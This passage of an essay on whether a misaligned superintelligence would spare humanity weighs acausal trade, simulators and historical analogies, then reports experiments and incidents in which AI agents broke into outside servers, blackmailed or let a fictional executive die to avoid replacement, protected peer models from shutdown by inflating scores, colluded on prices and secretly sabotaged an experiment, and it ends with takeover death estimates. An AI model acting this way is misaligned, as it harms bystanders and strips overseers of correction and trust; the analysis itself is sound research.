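The most obvious candidates to reward an AI for sparing humanity are people who built a friendly superintelligence where we failed. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of reality. If humanity succeeds in some branches, the survivors there could use part of their resources to advance the goals of AIs that spare people in the others.

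How much the survivors must offer depends on how common the successful branches are. If these make up a share *q* of all branches and an AI loses *c* by sparing people, the survivors must offer more than *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The table compares a living Earth, which loses an AI a billionth of its resources, with a reserve around a single star, which loses it one part in 10²¹.

| Share of branches in which humanity succeeds | Share of the survivors' resources needed for a living Earth | Share needed for one star |
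|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a thousand | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10 times all they have | 1 in 10¹¹ |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | More than they could ever have | 38 times all they have |

Soares argued in the discussion that the bottom row may be realistic. Someone can be 20 percent confident that humanity will succeed without thinking that it succeeds in 20 percent of branches, because the outcome may already be nearly certain even though we don't know which outcome it is. If success would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, humanity succeeds in only one branch in 2⁷⁵.

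Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought this far too pessimistic. A few decades of small chance events change which people are born, who falls ill and which governments make mistakes. Greenblatt argued that if one researcher's existence lowers the risk by even one part in 10 billion, a small amount of quantum luck must matter far more than Soares's figure allows. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough, but guessed that 75 starting now would not. Greenblatt seems right that the odds are better than one in 2⁷⁵, though he admitted that odds of one in 10 billion would make trade difficult. As the table shows, those odds would rule out a living Earth but not a small reserve.

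People in branches that split off earlier may be more likely to succeed, but they have less in common with us and many more doomed populations to help. Soares also objected that survivors wouldn't know whether to offer the AI paperclips or gold obelisks. Matolcsi replied that they could work out which goals such AIs usually have and divide what they offer in proportion, so each kind of AI could still expect its share.

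The survivors might also decide not to hand over what was promised. Wei Dai compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's promise to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult probably would keep a promise to spend one part in 100 million of his money on action figures. That reply is fair as long as the promised share stays that small, but Dai doubted that it would seem small to people who had found a use for every star.

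Aliens might also give an AI resources in exchange for sparing humanity. Greenblatt guesses that creatures that evolved, or their successors, control about half of all resources in the universe, and that many of them would contribute something to save others from extermination. Even if they controlled only a thousandth, he thinks they would have enough to prevent the worst killing. Soares asks why they would choose us, when they could use the same resources for other things and their charity would achieve more in places where a friendly AI was already in charge. Neither of them has evidence about what aliens want, but giving up a billionth of their resources would take so little generosity that Greenblatt's guess seems at least as reasonable as Soares's doubt.

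Bostrom suggested in 2024 that powerful civilisations, simulators or even gods might already have preferences or agreements that set norms for everyone else, including a new superintelligence. He calls this group the cosmic host and thinks we may have reason to build AIs that respect its norms. If those norms forbade killing one's makers, people would be safer. But Bostrom doesn't list the norms, and he warns against insisting that human ones must prevail. The host might give more weight to humans' treatment of AIs than to the reverse.

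### What would be left of humanity

An AI with a reason to preserve humanity would look for the way of doing so that took the fewest resources and still counted. The reward in Matolcsi's offer depends heavily on how the AI treats people. He would give it ten planets for leaving everyone alive and free on Earth, with deductions for each person killed, and another ten for improvements that people approved of. He would still give it two if only some free population survived, or if it killed everyone but ran them as conscious uploads.

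Suppose that the Earth is worth one planet to the AI and that uploads use almost no resources. Leaving people alone gains the AI ten planets if it is being tested and loses it one if it isn't, while killing people and keeping uploads of them gains it two planets if it is being tested. If *p* is the chance of a test, leaving people alone is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) planets and uploading them is worth 2*p*, so leaving them alone is better only if *p* is above one in nine. At a 5 percent chance of a test, the AI would kill everyone and keep the uploads. A weak argument for preserving humanity could therefore lead the AI to save copies of people while still killing the originals.

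Observers who only wanted proof that the AI had spared its makers might be satisfied with a few thousand people in a habitat, whatever their lives were like. Buyers of brain scans would not need anyone to be alive. When asked to assume that his arguments were wrong somewhere, Soares imagined the AI giving people "a few kilograms of computronium" (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) on which their minds could run. Preserving a living Earth would require observers who cared specifically about people staying alive and free, and who would offer more in return.

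Even the prospect of judgement by such observers might not prevent mass death during a takeover. Matolcsi accepts that an AI racing to seize the world would use nuclear weapons if they improved its chances. His simulators would deduct little more than one planet from its reward for killing a billion people, while a 1 percent better chance of winning would be worth more than a billion billion stars if the world turned out to be real.

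## What history suggests about the strong and the weak

We have many records of how people have treated animals and weaker people, but none of an alien or a simulator judging an AI. Writers on AI risk often compare humanity's position to that of horses, ants, extinct animals or colonised peoples.

### Horses after the motor car

Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives these figures for horses and mules in the United States:

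| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1945 | 11.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

The horse population fell by 88 percent in 45 years. Before that, new technology had seemed to do horses no harm. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, quoted on the website Fabius Maximus (2017), note that the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced the stagecoach. Horses still worked the farms and carried goods and passengers around the growing cities. Their owners could not have predicted from sixty years of rising demand what would happen once engines could do that work too.

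Farmers had nothing against horses, but tractors were faster, and *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that for some jobs they cut running costs per acre by up to half. Between 1948 and 1958, the number of animals slaughtered for pet food and other animal feed equalled about 40 percent of the fall in numbers on farms. But over the whole 45-year decline, the population shrank by less than 5 percent a year. Since a horse lives for about 25 years, owners could have caused most of that decline by breeding fewer foals. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so an AI that merely stopped needing human workers wouldn't shrink the human population in this way. It would also have to take what people live on or persuade them to have smaller families.

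Some horses remain because people like them, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page of their book's supplement. An earlier national count reported by US Equestrian supports this, with 3.9 million of the 9.2 million horses used for recreation and 2.7 million for showing. Yudkowsky and Soares add that far fewer would have survived if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride. They worry that humanity would fare similarly under an AI that preferred an altered version of it.

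The treatment of America's wild horses is an example of what slight concern can look like in practice. Congress protected them in 1971, although they do almost no work for anyone. The programme to manage them had a budget of $39.6 million in 2005, or about 16 millionths of federal spending. According to Kilby, the government decides how many may live on the range, gives some of them birth control, and had 26,000 in holding facilities by 2006. In 2004, to avoid paying for lifelong care, Congress allowed the unrestricted sale of animals that nobody would adopt.

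Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that machines are unlikely to replace people as they replaced horses. AIs are not a perfect substitute for people, as engines were for horses. Unlike horses, people can also use the new machines to become more productive, and can own them. These are good reasons to expect people to still have work while they are in charge. The reasons are much weaker after a takeover, when people would no longer own the AIs and might not control any machines.

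### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023) thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. An AI could tell us both, so she disagrees with people who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us and often cite ants as the reason. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects and looking for cracks in foundations. She estimates that a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and that for $5 they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clear of crumbs, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

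Grace concedes that ants can do things people can't, while AIs may eventually do everything people can. Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference is decisive. People can communicate with dogs and horses to some extent, but mostly own them instead of hiring them. Kiel Brennan-Marquez offers bees as a more hopeful comparison, since people have good reason to look after creatures whose pollination would be hard to replace, though that reason would disappear if somebody invented a cheaper pollinator.

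Grace's argument holds up best when the weaker side can offer to get out of the way. Suppose an exterminator charges $200 and the ants in your kitchen would leave for a $5 plate of honey. You and the ants would both gain from the deal, even if the ants had no useful skills. An AI might likewise find it easier to ask people to move than to kill them. But people would need somewhere to go. If the AI wanted the whole planet, it would have to build them somewhere else to live, and an indifferent AI would do that only if killing them took more resources. So Grace is right about ants, but her argument gives an AI reason to spare people mainly while they are still useful or able to fight back.

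### Animals that early humans wiped out

About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived, according to a 2008 estimate by the biologist Anthony Barnosky that Freitas-Groff uses. Researchers have debated how much of this was due to changes in the climate, but Freitas-Groff accepts the view that humans were the main cause.

Hunters could have wiped out large animals without meaning to, because large animals breed slowly. Suppose a herd of 10,000 can grow by at most 3 percent a year and hunters kill 4 percent. The herd then shrinks by about 1 percent a year. Someone who hunted for 30 years would see it fall by only a quarter, but after about 460 years only 100 animals would be left. The hunters wanted meat, and would have been better off if the herd had survived.

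A superintelligence would not make that mistake, because it would know if its industry were about to kill everyone. This makes the comparison less worrying if the AI cares slightly about people, since it could act on the knowledge, but makes no difference if the AI is indifferent. Knowledge has not been enough to make people stop, either. They now track wildlife closely and many of them care about it, yet the populations in one widely used index have fallen by an average of 69 percent since 1970.

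The closest biological comparison might be other human species, which needed much the same food and shelter as we do. Freitas-Groff examined about 18 of them and found that *Homo sapiens* might have helped wipe out one, the Neanderthals. The evidence about a second, *Homo floresiensis*, was too rough to rely on. Climate change seems to have caused most of the other extinctions, and some populations interbred with ours instead of dying out.

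### Conquest and rivalry

Colonial history is more useful for thinking about several AIs, because the conquerors were often each other's enemies. European states fought over colonies for centuries but still divided up most of Africa. In 1898 French and British troops confronted each other at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan. Their governments came close to war, then agreed the next year on a line between their territories. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that pairs AI risks with historical cases, notes that the Europeans settled such borders among themselves, with little regard for the societies that lived there. Their rivalry did not protect those societies. In the Congo alone, forced labour and the resulting disease and hunger killed millions, even though the colonisers wanted workers and had no reason to kill everyone.

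Indigenous peoples had their own rivalries, trading partners and alliances, and these could decide a war. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes how Hernán Cortés fled the Aztec capital and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city that was already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and this army brought down the Aztec Empire after smallpox had already killed many of its defenders. Kokotajlo adds that the Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region, though Tlaxcala did get something for its help, including its own local government under Spanish rule.

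Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, offers the conquest as a possible precedent for an AI takeover. An AI with few resources of its own could ally with humans who wanted to defeat other humans, then abandon its allies afterwards. People could also be in Tlaxcala's position if they sided with one AI against another. They might do better than the losers, but they would have no way to make the winner keep its word.

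Weaker groups sometimes did well for as long as stronger powers were rivals. In 1701 the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, made peace with France while keeping their alliance with Britain. For half a century both empires courted them with gifts and trade, because neither wanted them to join the other. Then Britain conquered French Canada, and its commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the gifts to Native allies. The Haudenosaunee were as strong as before, but Britain no longer had to compete with France for their support. People who played two AIs off against each other could lose their advantage just as quickly if the AIs merged or one of them won.

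The fate of the conquered also depended heavily on what the conquerors wanted. The East India Company began as a trading firm but came to rule much of India, where it lived off taxes that only a working population could pay. In Australia, settlers mostly wanted land. They seized it and devastated the Aboriginal population, whose work mattered much less to them. In the Caribbean, the Spanish did want workers, but as the Taíno died of disease and overwork, slave traders replaced them with captives from Africa. Being useful protected the weak only where the strong couldn't easily get the same work from someone else. This fits what happens in Thompson's model of self-interested AIs once machines can replace people.

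### Counting cases instead of choosing them

Anyone can find a historical case to suit their argument, and *Precedents for the Unprecedented* deliberately collects ones that ended badly. Freitas-Groff tried to be more systematic by using reference classes, which are sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to. For each class, the study estimates how often something comparable to human extinction happened, what share of resources the newcomer took, or both. These are the averages for the first 50 years:

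| Reference class | Chance of extinction | AI control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| A new, more capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other possible causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | – |

The species class has the most weight. Freitas-Groff based its figures on the half of megafauna species that died out after humans arrived, then adjusted for how unusual humans are. Of the eight species of great ape, apparently only ours has driven others extinct, so one estimate divides 50 percent by eight to get about 6 percent. Another divides it by the 450 species of primate to get 0.1 percent. The study also includes invasive mammals. Each new predator on an island raised the chance that a given bird species would die out by about 0.6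 percentage points, while new herbivores had no such effect.

Averages across all the classes give a 0.03 to 4 percent chance of extinction and put AI control of resources at 16 to 26 percent, depending on the kind of average. The species class has almost the same figure for both, so it doesn't show that powerful newcomers usually take over without killing everyone. The gap between the combined figures comes from the other classes. Asteroids and similar threats lower the extinction figure and don't affect the control figure. Governments and companies, which control a lot and have never wiped out humanity, count only towards control.

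"Control" here also means something much weaker than takeover. For AI systems so far, it means the share of the economy that AI might come to run, and for earlier inventions, the chance that an invention transforms society. Freitas-Groff replied to readers that people could still be deciding what the AIs did with those resources. He roughly guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 percent of our future, and he thought extinction was more likely than his reference classes implied.

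The arithmetic also seems to be wrong. The 30.5 percent for AI systems is lower than the smallest estimate that went into it, 34.3 percent, which can't be true of a properly weighted average. Correcting the error would raise the figure for control.

The division by eight is a bigger problem for the present question. It makes sense if you don't know whether a new AI will turn out more like a human or a gorilla, but an AI that has already taken over is clearly in the human position. The undivided figures therefore seem more relevant: about 50 percent for megafauna extinctions and 16 percent for mammal extinctions that may happen over the next century. Even these are only shares of species, and people are more adaptable and widespread than mammoths were.

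### Where the comparisons break down

The historical cases show that the strong can destroy the weak without hating them. But they are a poor guide to how often an AI would do so, because three things that restrained human conquerors might not restrain an AI.

Conquerors usually depended on the people they ruled for food, taxes and labour. They couldn't build replacements for them, and when enslaved workers in the Caribbean died, slave traders could only replace them with other people. Conquerors also shared moral feelings with their victims, which sometimes restrained them. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas spent decades denouncing Spanish cruelty in the Americas, and in 1542 the king banned the enslavement of Native people, partly because of him. After settlers in Peru rebelled, the king withdrew some of that year's reforms. An AI might have no moral feelings that someone like Las Casas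 could appeal to.

The comparisons may also make an AI look more dangerous than it would be, because the people in them had a lot to gain. A farmer who kept his horses could pay twice as much to work an acre, and a settler who left the land alone had no farm. An AI that had already won would probably lose less than a billionth of its resources by sparing humanity. Few people have ever been able to save a whole population by giving up so little. Even the share of federal spending that goes to America's wild horses is thousands of times larger than a billionth.

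## What experiments and incidents with present AI systems show

How an AI would treat people depends on its training, which we can't learn about from history. Experiments on today's AI systems and incidents involving them are more direct evidence. No AI has yet been in a position to choose whether humanity survives, so this evidence is about smaller choices, such as whether an AI will take what belongs to others or harm a person in its way.

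### Agents that took what nobody gave them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To measure how well the agents could hack, OpenAI gave each one a piece of software to break into. It tried to cut the agents off from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online anyway, pooled computing power from separate tests, and took control of machines at other companies.

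Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took no part.

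Many of the agents that did take part had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents soon worked out the answers by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program. OpenAI's version of it made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

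This incident is the clearest real example so far of an AI taking resources for an instrumental reason. The agents were not hostile to Hugging Face. Some recognised that they were attacking an unrelated company, and one called this "arguably unauthorized" before deciding that the goal came first. They gave the company's interests less weight than what they expected to gain. Some also stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to gather passwords and other means of access that might be useful to the group.

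The incident also weakens the hope that an AI with a limited task will stop when it has finished. These agents already had the answer to their limited task, but they kept going for days because they weren't sure the answer would count.

But OpenAI had told the agents to hack something and had reduced their usual safeguards. CyberScoop reported that the model behind most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. An agent trained for routine office work might have given up. OpenAI was also slow to react. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI later locked away the model and delayed some of its training runs.

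In another case, engineers training a coding agent on Alibaba's cloud servers traced a series of firewall alerts to the agent itself. They reported that it had used some of the training processors to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had asked it to and its tasks didn't require it. Some outsiders suspect that the engineers overlooked another cause, such as an employee or a hidden instruction in something the agent had read. If the engineers are right, the agent did what Bostrom's thesis predicts, since money is useful for almost any goal. But it may have been copying what people often do with spare processors, without any plan for the money.

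Neither case shows an AI with a lasting ambition to control resources. Similarly, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals, but it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Such an AI would be most likely to harm people as a side effect, like the AI whose fusion plants overheat the Earth.

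### Harming a person who is in the way

An AI could also harm people because it sees them as a threat. Anthropic's experiment *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, separated this motive from others. Researchers gave 16 leading models from several companies the role of Alex, an AI that handles email for a fictional company. In one version, Alex learns that an executive called Kyle will replace it that afternoon and that Kyle is having an affair.

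The researchers varied whether Alex faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with Alex's assigned goal, which was usually to serve American interests. When there was a conflict but no threat of replacement, Alex could leak secret blueprints to a rival company that claimed to share that goal. In the most extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room with dangerous heat and too little oxygen, and Alex could cancel the automatic call for help.

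The table shows how many times out of 100 some of the models did each of these things.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflict only | Letting Kyle die: replacement and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 | 54 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 | 85 |
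| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

When Alex faced neither replacement nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and there was only one leak, by Llama 4 Maverick. So none of the models seemed to want to hurt Kyle for its own sake.

The motives differed between models. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Kyle merely to avoid replacement but nearly always leaked secrets to serve its goal. Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed him even when its replacement would have had the same goals, which suggests it gave some weight to its own survival. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the blackmail came from a real desire to survive, bad reasoning about what was good for the company, or suspicion of the emails.

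The leak rate also depended heavily on the model's goal. Claude Opus 4 leaked secrets in 84 percent of runs when its goal was to protect individual autonomy, but in only 2 percent when its goal was to put ethical principles first. It leaked in some runs with each of the eight goals Anthropic tried, including pairs of opposites. This fits the idea that very different goals can lead to the same harmful means.

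Even in the worst of these results, where an AI lets Kyle die to prevent its replacement, the AI has no reason to harm anyone else. The experiment is therefore evidence that an AI could kill particular people to avoid being shut down, but much weaker evidence that it would kill everyone for that reason.

The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left Alex no honest way to succeed and rewrote the scenarios until two Claude models misbehaved often. They found that models preferred ethical methods when any were available. But a direct order not to exploit personal affairs only reduced Claude Opus 4's rate of blackmail from 96 to 37 percent.

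### What later models do

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. That is a great improvement, although a model that blackmails up to about 3 percent of the time could still complete 100 runs without doing so.

The training behind this improvement is relevant to whether people can make an AI care slightly about them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well, even though they looked nothing like the tests.

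These results support Christiano's view that training can make an AI behave as though it cares about people, and suggest that this behaviour can carry over to new situations. They don't rule out Soares's worry that an AI may behave well without caring about the right things. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training, so its blackmail score alone would have made it look safer than it was.

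Newer models will also sometimes override people for reasons other than their own survival. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in models from six companies. In one fictional scenario, an AI working in a laboratory had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to say it no longer consented. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often secretly undid the experiment. Several other models interfered too, but nearly always told the team. The search was designed to find striking failures, so it can't show how common they are.

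### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave AI agents a more direct reason to kill, since they could take their victims' energy. The experiment is based on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple creatures compete for food. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid and use up energy when they move, stay still or reproduce. They can gather more energy, share it, or kill another agent for it. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The instructions list these rules but don't tell the agents to survive.

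GPT-4o agents in a large world with energy to gather often shared and occasionally attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked at times, while GPT-4.1 mini agents mostly tried to reproduce.

To test extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. Staying still used one unit per step, so an agent could roughly double its remaining life by immediately killing the other. The researchers then told the agents that they were players in a simulation game and repeated the test.

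| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |

One agent apologised before attacking and said it needed energy to survive. In many other trials, the agents searched for energy together until both died.

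The difference between the models is more informative than the highest attack rate. GPT-4o usually killed to survive a few more steps, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away in the same position. Every model had the same general incentive to take resources, so that incentive can't explain the difference. Something in their training must have made some of them more willing to act on it.

The study is small, though. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests about six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials normally and in one of six when told it was a game, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. The attack rates under scarcity are also hard to compare with those in the larger world, where each agent had many chances to attack.

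Masumori and Ikegami's results don't clearly support their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the test of extreme scarcity. In a separate test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a strip of deadly poison. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it had to cross the poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went into the poison every time. If these models had a survival instinct, it was weaker than their tendency to follow instructions.

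### Threats between AIs

A rival AI could protect people by threatening to punish an attack on them, but only if the threat made the attacker back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested something similar by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing countries in a nuclear crisis. It found that threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. No model ever gave way or withdrew, even under severe pressure, though some reduced their level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

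The study also found that conflicts sped up when both sides' threats were highly credible. This is a problem for deterrence, because a threat that is too weak can fail, but making it more credible can worsen the conflict. In the earlier example, a credible threat from B would make A more dangerous to people caught between the two AIs.

These models were acting as human leaders, however, and their behaviour fitted several well-known theories of human conflict. They had nothing of their own at stake, unlike an AI that expected to control half of everything. The results are a reason not to rely on present models to manage a crisis, but they are weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would back down when this was clearly in its interest.

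### Deals that leave others out

AIs cooperate much more readily in pricing experiments, at customers' expense. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports experiments in which models set prices in simulated markets with only a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, though no one had told them to collude.

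Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price. One could earn 15 for a week by undercutting the other, but this would start a price war in which both earned 5 a week. The undercutter would gain 5 once and lose 5 in every later week, so both sellers keep their prices high without discussing it. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars helped keep the models' prices up. They also found that seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices.

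*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that when AI agents sold several products, they divided up the market. Researchers had already seen older pricing programs collude, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that those programs often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them. Language models can apparently start colluding almost at once.

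The customers in these experiments are in much the same position as people would be if rival AIs divided the world among themselves. The sellers reached an outcome that was good for them and bad for the customers without reading each other's code or making promises. But the sellers interacted repeatedly and could punish each other later, while two AIs deciding whether to destroy each other might interact only once.

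### AIs that protect each other

People could rely on AIs to check each other only if the checkers were willing to report what they found. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests in which models could protect another model from being shut down. Every model tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, did so in at least some cases. Some inflated the scores of poorly performing models, and some interfered with the shutdown itself. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the computer scientist Dawn Song stressed that the prompts never mentioned protecting other models.

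Such loyalty would weaken Drexler's plan to make collusion risky by using many checkers. If ten independent checkers each have a 20 percent chance of reporting a plot, the chance that at least one reports it is 89 percent. If loyalty cut each checker's chance to 2 percent, the combined chance would fall to 18 percent. Training the checkers differently might not help much, since models from competing companies all showed the same tendency.

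In the Hugging Face incident, agents with different tasks also shared discoveries, divided up the work and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. When one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. But many of these agents were copies of the same model, and they were all trying to beat the same scoring program. AIs with conflicting goals would have less reason to help each other. Even these agents got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

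Peer-preservation also bears on whether training would give an AI any concern for people. Nobody gave these models the goal of protecting other AIs, so they apparently acquired it in training, perhaps by imitating how people treat colleagues. This fits Christiano's expectation that AIs will have a messy mix of partly human preferences. But this preference benefited other AIs, and the models deceived people to act on it. These models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, even though both have perfect scores on the blackmail test.

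### Test awareness, prompts and role-play

Models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes the results of experiments harder to interpret. Anthropic ran one version of the blackmail scenario 500 times in which it told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use.

| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Share of runs | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| This is a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
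| This is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |

If these statements reflect what the model believed, tests may make models look safer than they are. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produces its behaviour, and some evidence suggests otherwise. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment more often than any other model, and it also remarked most often that it might be in a test.

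Believing that a situation isn't real can also make an AI less careful. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that several Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises from an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

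Anthropic found that Claude never tried to work with other agents or hide what it had done, and sometimes tried to stop the exercise. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

This complicates the hope that an AI would spare people in case its world was a simulation. Claude had instructions to attack and a reason to think nobody could get hurt. An AI in a similar position might conclude that the people around it weren't real.

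Prompts can also supply the motive an experiment is meant to detect. In the blackmail tests, researchers usually gave the model a strong goal, then showed it a threat and a secret it could use. Anthropic itself compares the secret to Chekhov's gun, a detail that a story introduces only because it will matter later. In the energy experiments, the instructions listed killing as a way to get energy and asked for the agent's "thoughts and feelings". A model trained on human stories might well continue such a prompt with a struggle for survival.

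Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely what happened with the older Claude models. In their view, Claude read the blackmail prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected a fictional AI to behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This gives some support to Turchin's worry that AIs will learn bad behaviour from what people write about them.

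If role-play is the cause, the tests are weaker evidence of what an AI ultimately wants, but the behaviour could still be dangerous, since an AI playing a villain can still send a real blackmail email. Role-play does not explain the attack on Hugging Face well. The agents' talk of being a "swarm" may come partly from science fiction, but they were trying to pass a test, and no prompt had given them a villain to play or threatened them with replacement.

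## How likely experts think extinction is after a takeover

Experiments on present AI systems can't show how likely a far more powerful AI would be to kill everyone. Several researchers have given estimates anyway, but they are often estimating different things. If you think there is a 20 percent chance that AIs take over, and a 25 percent chance that everyone dies if they do, then you think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction by that route. People quote all three kinds of figure as "the risk from AI".

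### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate in his Redwood Research notes. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent if misaligned AIs take over. Across the possible outcomes of a takeover, he expects an average of about half of the people now alive to die.

Most of his 25 percent comes from industrial expansion, in which the AIs' industry makes the Earth unlivable. He reasons as follows:

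1. There is an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care slightly about them or because someone else would reward them for it.
2. There is a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing each other. That leaves 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70 percent, in which people survive the expansion.
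3. There is a 30 percent chance that the motive is large, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This lowers the 20 percent in the previous step to about 15, and 0.85 × 0.85 is about 72 percent.
4. The AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which raises the figure slightly, to about 75 percent.

So he gives a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, and a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain how he gets from 25 to 15. But 15 percent is also the chance he gives that the AIs have no motive to keep people alive, and in that case he expects everyone to die. The other 10 points would then be cases in which the AIs have such a motive but it saves only some people.

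He adds a 4 percent chance that the AIs cause extinction because they actively want to kill people. Finally, if industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone, he gives a 5 percent chance that the AIs do so in order to win power or keep it. If these causes are independent, the chance that anyone survives all of them is

0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 78%

which leaves a 22 percent chance of extinction. Greenblatt rounds this to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he thinks about 35 percent of people would die on average, so the expected share of deaths is 25 + 0.75 × 35, or about 51 percent.

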